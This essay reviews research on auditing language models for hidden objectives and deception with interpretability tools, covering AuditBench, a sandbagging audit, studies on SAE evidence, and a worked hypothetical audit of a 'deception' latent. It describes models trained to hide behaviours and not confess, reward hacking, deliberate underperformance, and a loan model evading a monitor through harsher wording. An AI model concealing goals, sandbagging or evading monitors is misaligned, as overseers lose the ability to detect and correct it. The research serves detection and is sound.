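The best evidence on whether access to a model's internals helps comes from audits where the right answer is known. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

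Seth and Sankarapu cite the exercise as a success for interpretability, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team that had no access to the data. But the data alone might have revealed the objective, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the tools contributed. The exercise also had only four teams. If access made no difference and three of them were going to succeed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the team with less access was the one that failed.

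In another 2025 exercise, Taylor and colleagues had auditors look for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Auditors with only black-box access, who saw only the models' outputs, couldn't identify the sandbagging models.

### AuditBench

Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat, because people can't audit the same model again once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces the people with an AI investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations. They instilled each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess using one of two methods. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

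The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Each tool had 16 runs on every target, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
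| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work by prompting. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat, so most of the benefit came from trying many different prompts. SAEs helped little on any type of target.

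The SAE tool had two handicaps. First, it showed the investigator which latents were active on 50 generic prompts, whereas the helper model could write new prompts based on the investigator's hints. Some behaviours appear only in particular contexts. One model gave unfailingly positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, which generic prompts would probably not reveal. Second, the SAEs were built for the original Llama model, so they may have had no latents for what the later training added. AuditBench is therefore a fair test of one practical way to use public SAEs, but it doesn't show how well an SAE trained on the audited model would do.

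SAEs did help in one case, where a model was sceptical of AI regulation but revealed this only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator discovered the scepticism in one of 16 runs using chat. With SAEs, it succeeded in eight, because latents related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the prompting tools did better, with 15 successes each.

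In another case, the investigator didn't follow up on a relevant clue from the SAE. The target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable investigator might make better use of such clues.

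Training also affected which tools worked. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and were then penalised for confessing. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. All 56 models acquired their behaviours through narrow training on top of one base model, which may make them easier to audit than a model whose problems developed gradually.

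### Audit reports that cite irrelevant evidence

SAE evidence can also make a report look better supported than it is. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, a July workshop paper, Yoo (2026) asked a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The auditor had to identify issues in each passage and cite evidence for its findings. Some reports could cite notes on the text, and others could cite SAE labels and other records of how a second model, Gemma 2 2B, processed it. As a control, Yoo gave the auditor these records from a different passage without telling it.

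Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better in every column except misuse, which measures whether a report overstates what internal evidence shows, cites it too much, or relies on irrelevant evidence.

| Evidence besides the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
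| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited 93.2% of the available SAE entries when the evidence came from the right passage and 95.9% when it came from another passage, so it apparently cited almost any SAE label it was given. The sample is small, though, as these percentages imply about 73 SAE entries across the 60 passages, little more than one per report. The auditor was more selective with other kinds of evidence, citing only 3% of steering results, for example.

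The 60 reports that used evidence from another passage averaged 5.00 for misuse, the maximum, so every one must have received that score. Of these, 39 also scored at least 4 for correctness, meaning they were largely right about the passage while citing irrelevant evidence. They could be right because the auditor still had the passage itself. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions were plausible would have missed the problem, and only three of the 39 reports warned that their evidence was weak.

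The results may not carry over to other audits. Yoo used one small auditor model, and a stronger one might detect that a label about transparency has nothing to do with a passage about complaints. The study didn't test whether human auditors would make the same mistake. The auditor also had little need for internal evidence, since a policy passage means the same thing whatever happens inside Gemma. In an audit for deception, the model's internals could be the main evidence.

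Reports based on both kinds of evidence were the most useful, but they drew on about 23 items on average, compared with three for notes alone, so the improvement may come from quantity. The swapped-evidence control is worth copying because it tests whether the SAE evidence matters. If a report's conclusion and confidence stay the same when its SAE evidence is replaced with evidence from another case, the SAE evidence added nothing.

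### Proposed standards for interpretability claims

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls on researchers to develop shared guidelines for reviewing claims about a model's internals. Its motivating example is two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that each was partly right, but that their methods prevented a direct comparison of the two.

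One proposal is a public platform where people can post replications, failed experiments and criticism after a paper appears. Practices that prove useful there would become guidelines, and another system would track which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. The proposal's draft guideline for SAEs is to measure a latent's recall and use interventions to check that its misses aren't due to feature absorption. Its more general guidelines include using random baselines and testing on data the researcher hasn't hand-picked.

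These are sensible requirements, but a researcher could meet them with weak tests. For example, an SAE with a frozen random decoder counts as a random baseline but is a weak one for testing labels. Lan and colleagues themselves warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist, and say nobody should rely on an audit system before people have tested it in practice. The absorption guideline requires interventions, so an outsider couldn't apply it to a closed model without the developer's help.

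Lin and Liu focus on what researchers should disclose. In a *Position* paper on causal claims in interpretability, they ask anyone who makes such a claim to say that it is causal, explain how the evidence supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and state what would change if they were false. For SAEs, they list four assumptions:

- The dictionary matches the directions the model really uses.
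- Its features can't be broken down further.
- Each feature stands for one concept.
- The dictionary includes every feature that matters causally.

Earlier evidence casts doubt on all four, at least as general assumptions, but some causal claims don't depend on them. If removing a latent's direction stops a model from deceiving people on a set of prompts, that edit affects deception on those prompts, even if the dictionary is incomplete. The assumptions matter when a developer also claims that the latent is the model's concept of deception, or that the model must be honest when the latent is inactive.

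Lin and Liu examined ten hand-picked papers and found none with a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness or monosemanticity to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true. For another 30 papers, two people read only the titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could tell what the abstracts left out but not whether the papers had a section on assumptions.

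The two readers agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The study interprets this as a sign that current disclosures are unclear. The low agreement also suggests that a disclosure rule would need a stricter definition before an auditor could enforce it.

### Whether behavioural tests are enough

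Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now expect evidence that behavioural tests can't provide, such as proof that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same test results as one that never had it, so no number of passed tests can distinguish them. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on demographic bias.

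An audit that finds nothing can be weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, as a rough calculation from AuditBench's success rates shows. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden behaviour, and the audit never reports one that isn't there. If the audit would find a real one 58% of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, then finding nothing lowers the chance to 30%. If it would find one only 22% of the time, the average success rate on the hardest targets, the chance falls only to 44%. Real audits also produce false alarms, which AuditBench doesn't measure.

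Seth and Sankarapu also compare what 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks require with the access that outside evaluators normally get, and call the shortfall the audit gap. They judge that more structured access could close the gap for the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models with systemic risk, but that current tools could not close it for SB-53, California's law on frontier AI. Their ratings don't always follow their own definition. For example, they list the Council of Europe's AI convention as needing only behavioural evidence, which evaluators can already collect, but still rate it as having a gap. The argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on these ratings.

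Even with access to a model's internals, auditors can't prove that an objective is absent, since an SAE may have no latent for it. Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability isn't yet mature enough to solve this problem alone. They propose adding internal evidence to the voluntary agreements under which evaluators test models before release, and they list linear probes, activation patching, and comparisons of a model before and after training, but not SAEs.

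The case for probes rests partly on an experiment in which they caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe this accurate would still raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive response it caught. It might also miss kinds of deception that nobody thought to test.

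## A worked example of an outside audit

There is no agreed standard for auditing claims about SAE latents, as Lan and colleagues point out, so the audit below is only an illustration. Results without a named source are hypothetical. Suppose a developer claims that 90% of its SAE's 65,536 latents are interpretable, and that one of them, labelled "deception", detects deceptive text. The auditor has the SAE's weights, the latents' labels and the language model's weights.

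### Decisions before the first test

The auditor first writes down what would count as success, adopting the test and pass mark from *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026). In this test, a language model uses a latent's label to predict how strongly the latent fires on each of 50 texts, which are drawn from the whole range of firing strengths. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, and every latent needs at least 0.7 to pass.

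The auditor also has to decide which latents to include in the pass rate. Suppose 30 of 200 latents fire too rarely to score, and 153 of the other 170 pass. The pass rate is 90% if the auditor leaves out the 30 and 77% if the auditor counts them as failures. This developer's claim covers all latents, so the auditor counts the rare latents as failures.

For the "deception" latent, the auditor defines deceptive text as a passage whose author is trying to make a reader believe something the author thinks is false. The auditor collects texts that fit this definition before seeing where the latent fires, because those examples could influence which texts the auditor picks.

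Next, the auditor uses a checksum to confirm that the SAE is the one the developer described. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one weight would change it. The developer publishes the checksum with the claim, and the auditor recomputes it before drawing any latents, so the developer can't swap in an SAE that does better on the ones drawn.

A matching checksum doesn't show that the SAE belongs to the released model, so the auditor also runs the model on new text and compares the SAE's explained variance with the developer's figure. A single token can badly distort this comparison. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, found that including the start-of-text position changed the explained variance of one Gemma Scope SAE from 86% to −350%.

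### The dictionary claim

The auditor draws 200 latents at random, and 170 pass. That is 85%, but another sample would give a slightly different share. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results from small samples. With a pass share p, a sample of n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

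For 170 out of 200, this gives

(0.8596 ± 0.0504) / 1.0192 = 79.4% to 89.3%

The whole interval is below 90%, so the claim fails. If 90% of all the latents passed, a random sample of 200 would contain 170 or fewer passing latents only about 1.6% of the time.

A sample of this size could refute the claim, but the result would often be inconclusive. The interval is entirely below 90% for 171 passes or fewer and entirely above it for 189 or more, so 172 to 188 passes would leave the claim undecided. Narrowing the interval to about two percentage points either way would take roughly 1,200 latents.

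Hand-picked examples would have hidden the failure. If 85% of the latents pass, the developer has about 55,700 good ones and can easily fill a gallery with 200 of them. The formula would then give an interval of 98–100%, but this would be meaningless because the formula assumes a random sample. Even if only 1% of the dictionary passed, there would be enough good latents for three such galleries.

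The auditor should also fix the sample size in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers often monitor results and adjust their tests as they go, which ordinary confidence intervals don't account for. An auditor who tested the claim at the 5% level at four evenly spaced points during sampling, and stopped at the first rejection, would reject a true claim about 13% of the time.

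The judge is a language model, but the developer presumably means that people can understand the latents. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running statistics directly on a judge's scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. A better method, prediction-powered inference, uses a smaller set of human answers to estimate and remove the judge's bias. Suppose people and the judge both assess another 50 random latents. The judge passes five that people fail and fails one that people pass, so its pass rate is too high by 4/50, or eight percentage points. The corrected share is 77%, with a rough interval of 66–88%. The claim still fails, but most of the uncertainty now comes from the small human sample.

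The 170 passing latents are an unreliable list of good ones. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, average scores changed little when the researchers drew different text excerpts, but the scores of individual latents changed a lot. For three of the four scores tested, the ten or twenty best latents from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as expected by chance. The auditor can therefore report the share that passed, but should repeat the test on new excerpts before vouching for any particular latent.

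As a baseline, the auditor scores 200 latents from an SAE with a random encoder but the same width and L0 as the developer's. If 60 pass, the interval is 24–37%, so the developer's SAE is clearly better.

### Precision at every firing strength

For the "deception" latent, the auditor runs a million passages of ordinary text through the model, and the latent fires on 10,000. Raters read 100 passages from each of three bands of firing strength, without knowing which band a passage came from:

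| Firing strength | Passages in the band | Deceptive, out of 100 sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 7,000 | 20 |
| Medium | 2,500 | 60 |
| Strong | 500 | 95 |

Each band has to count in proportion to its size, so precision is

0.70 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.05 × 95% = 34%

The variance of this estimate is the sum, over the bands, of p(1 − p)/100 times the square of the band's weight. Its square root, the standard error, is 3.1 percentage points, which gives an interval of about 28–40%. Reading only the strongest firings would have given an estimate of 95%, and pooling the 300 passages without weights would have given 58%.

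The developer may reply that only strong firings should count. That is legitimate, but the same threshold must then apply to recall, which will be much lower.

Raters also make mistakes. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time, even when judging whether images showed simple concepts. If three raters made independent mistakes at that rate, their majority would be wrong about 5% of the time. The error rate could be higher for deception, because deception is harder to judge and raters may all misread the same passage.

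A separate set of honest texts can show what causes the latent's false positives. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models (2026)* lists latents that its researchers linked to deception. The most frequent had labels such as "obscuring information", "negation and inability" and "secrets/confidentiality", and two mentioned data privacy. *Case Study*, a web page on the validity of SAE features, says that a "deception" latent might also fire on sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals. The auditor could write 100 honest passages about passwords, surprise parties and privacy policies. If the latent fires on 70 of them, "secrecy" is probably a better label. These results shouldn't go into the precision estimate, because such passages are much rarer in ordinary text than in this set.

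### Recall on texts gathered without the autoencoder

To measure recall, the auditor needs deceptive texts chosen without using the latent. Random sampling would be the cleanest way to find them, but it takes too much work. If about one passage in 180 is deceptive, finding 300 would mean reading around 53,000, and a rater with a 13% error rate would also mislabel nearly 7,000 honest ones as deceptive. The auditor instead gathers 300 passages from sources where other evidence establishes the deception, such as fraud cases and games with records of players' secret roles.

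The latent fires on 180 of the 300, so recall is 60%, with a Wilson interval of 54–65%. That average hides large differences:

| Kind of deception | Texts | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 100 | 85 |
| False excuses | 100 | 70 |
| Misleading omissions | 100 | 25 |

For omissions, the interval is only 18–34%. The overall figure depends on the mix the auditor chose, so the report should give recall for each kind.

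The interval is also valid only if the texts are independent. If the auditor had written five versions of each of 60 stories, and the latent's response was always the same for all five, there would be only 60 independent observations and the interval would be 47–71%.

Recall can be far worse than in this example. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game where lying about their secret role helped them win. All 38 models lied at least once. When the team examined transcripts with Gemma Scope, latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the examples. Only one of the expected latents, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. The team calls its results preliminary, and some models played only two games.

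### Correcting for the base rate

Precision depends on how common deception is. In the audit, 34% of the 10,000 firings are correct, or about 3,375. If recall is 60%, the million passages contain about 5,625 deceptive ones, a base rate of 0.56%. The latent also fires on 6,625 of the 994,375 honest passages, a false-alarm rate f of 0.67%. For recall r and another base rate π,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

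| Share of texts that are deceptive | Precision | False alarms per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test | 99% | 0.01 |
| 0.56%, as in the audit | 34% | 2 |
| 0.01%, one in 10,000 | 0.9% | 111 |

A developer who tested the latent on equal numbers of honest and deceptive texts could therefore truthfully report 99%. The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same in each setting, so anyone using the latent would have to check both rates on their own text.

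The latent also needs a baseline. The auditor uses half of the labelled texts to find the best deception detector in the random-encoder SAE, then compares it with the developer's latent on the other half. The auditor also trains an ordinary probe on the first half to test whether the SAE offers any advantage as a detector. *Beyond Liars' Bench (2026)* found that SAE features from Gemma 2 27B generally did no better than the model's ordinary activations across several categories of lies, which suggests that the SAE may offer no advantage.

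### A second autoencoder

So far, the latent could still be a quirk of one training run. The auditor trains another SAE with a new seed and looks for a counterpart. A similar decoder direction isn't enough, because two latents can point the same way and fire on different texts. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares what the two latents add to the activations. The squared difference, relative to the first latent's contribution, is

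1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their firing strengths across the data, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li's pass mark is 0.25. Two equally strong latents with nearly identical directions (c = 0.95) but poor agreement on when to fire (ρ = 0.5) have an error of 1.05 and fail badly.

Li also removed each latent and its counterpart separately and compared the effects on the network's output, using the same limit of 0.25. In SAEs for two vision models, 12–70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, so a pass is strong evidence that the two latents do the same thing.

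The second SAE needs as much training data as the first. Noël trained six small SAEs on a consumer graphics card in about four hours, but used only 12 million tokens for each. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on so little data share few latents with a fully trained one, so a missing counterpart would be weak evidence about the developer's latent.

The auditor can also train an SAE with the original seed and twice the L0. If the "deception" latent's counterpart in the new SAE lacks a large fiction component that the original had, the original was probably a mixture of deception and fiction. Changing the seed and L0 together would save a training run, but if the counterpart then disappeared, the auditor wouldn't know which change was responsible.

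### Ablation with matched controls

Last, the auditor tests whether the model uses the latent's direction when it deceives. The auditor finds 200 prompts on which the model lies without any steering, then removes the latent's contribution. The model still lies on 130 of them, but this result needs controls.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions (2026)* shows how to choose control latents. Removing nine latents that seemed important for a word-labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18%. Removing other sets of nine latents, matched for firing frequency and average strength, left accuracy at 94% on average across 20 sets. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding (2026)* matches the size of the edit instead, by adding random latents to the control set until their combined contribution vector is about as long as the one being tested.

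An auditor testing one latent needs at least 20 controls. If the "deception" latent were no different from its 20 controls, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of having the largest effect. With five controls, the chance would be 1 in 6. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary? (2026)* uses five controls per latent, which is enough there because it pools the results for thousands of latents.

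Some control latents should also fire on related subjects, such as secrecy. Zhang and Wang caution that matching latents by frequency doesn't rule out differences in content. If removing a "secrecy" latent stops as many lies as removing the "deception" latent, the effect isn't specific to the "deception" latent.

The auditor must also decide in advance where in the text to make the edit. Researchers often choose the token on which a latent fires most strongly, but that token depends on the SAE. Noël compared Gemma Scope SAEs for the same model and found that matched latents had the same strongest token only 30–48% of the time. The auditor can avoid this choice by removing the latent at every token where it fires. When comparing two SAEs, the auditor should use the same tokens for both.

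### What each test rules out

The auditor starts with the tests that take the least time and compute, because a failure may make the more demanding ones unnecessary. For example, if the latent's recall is only 2%, it is useless as a general detector, whatever a second SAE would show.

| Test | Explanation it can rule out | Access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum and explained variance | The developer supplied a different SAE, or one for another model | SAE and activations | A few minutes of computing |
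| Random draw | The developer showed only its best latents | SAE, labels and activations | Running the model on a large body of text |
| Precision by strength | The label fits only the strongest firings | Activations on ordinary text | People to read 300 passages |
| Recall on independent texts | The latent covers only some kinds of deception | Activations on the auditor's texts | Finding the texts |
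| Random encoder | Any large, sparse dictionary would do as well | Activations | Scoring the tests again |
| Second seed or L0 | The latent depends on one run or setting | Enough activations to train an SAE | As much computing as the original SAE, for each new one |
| Ablation | The latent accompanies lying but has no effect on it | Model weights, or edits run by the developer | About 4,200 edited answers for 200 prompts |

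### What the audit can't settle

People may disagree about which texts are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. A model playing a liar in a story may only be following instructions. A prompt may also change what a model believes, so that a false answer is honest.

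In one example, training rewarded a loan-assessment model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically in its summaries, which got past the monitor. The summaries alone don't show whether the model planned to hide its bias or simply acquired a habit of harsher wording.

Such disagreements can change the result more than sampling error does. Suppose 90 of the 300 recall texts are role-play, and the latent fires on 81 of them. Excluding those texts lowers recall from 60% to 47% (99 of 210), with an interval of 41–54%. A larger sample would narrow the intervals for both figures but wouldn't settle which figure is right. The auditor can only publish the definition and report recall with and without the role-play texts.

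The audit also can't measure recall for kinds of deception that nobody thought to collect examples of, and it doesn't establish that the model itself intends to deceive.

### What the auditor may say

Researchers have begun to check whether the wording of interpretability claims matches the evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise (2026)* describes a pilot study that compared the language of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. An auditor can avoid overclaiming by deciding on the wording before seeing the results:

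| Result | Strongest justified statement |
|---|---|
| 170 of 200 random latents pass | "About 85% of the latents pass this test. The claim of 90% is not supported." |
| 180 of 200 pass | "The result is compatible with 90%, but the true share could be anywhere from 85% to 93%." |
| All 200 latents in the developer's gallery pass | "At least 200 latents pass." |
| A random encoder passes about as often | "This score is no evidence that the SAE learned anything." |
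| Precision is 34% and recall 60% | "On ordinary text, about a third of the latent's firings are correct. It fires on about 60% of our deceptive texts, but misses most omissions." |
| Precision is high and recall low | "When the latent fires, the text is probably deceptive. When it doesn't, we learn little." |
| Precision and recall are both high | "The latent detects the kinds of deceptive text we tested, where deception is about this common." |
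| A second SAE has a latent that fires on the same texts | "The detector doesn't depend on a single training run." |
| Removing the latent stops more lies than removing any of 20 controls | "The latent's direction affects whether the model lies on prompts like these." |
| Removing it has no more effect than the controls | "We found no evidence that the model relies on this latent to lie. Other latents may do the same job." |
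| The latent passes every test | "The latent detects the kinds of deceptive text we tested, and its direction contributes to lying on prompts like these. Its silence doesn't prove that the model is honest." |
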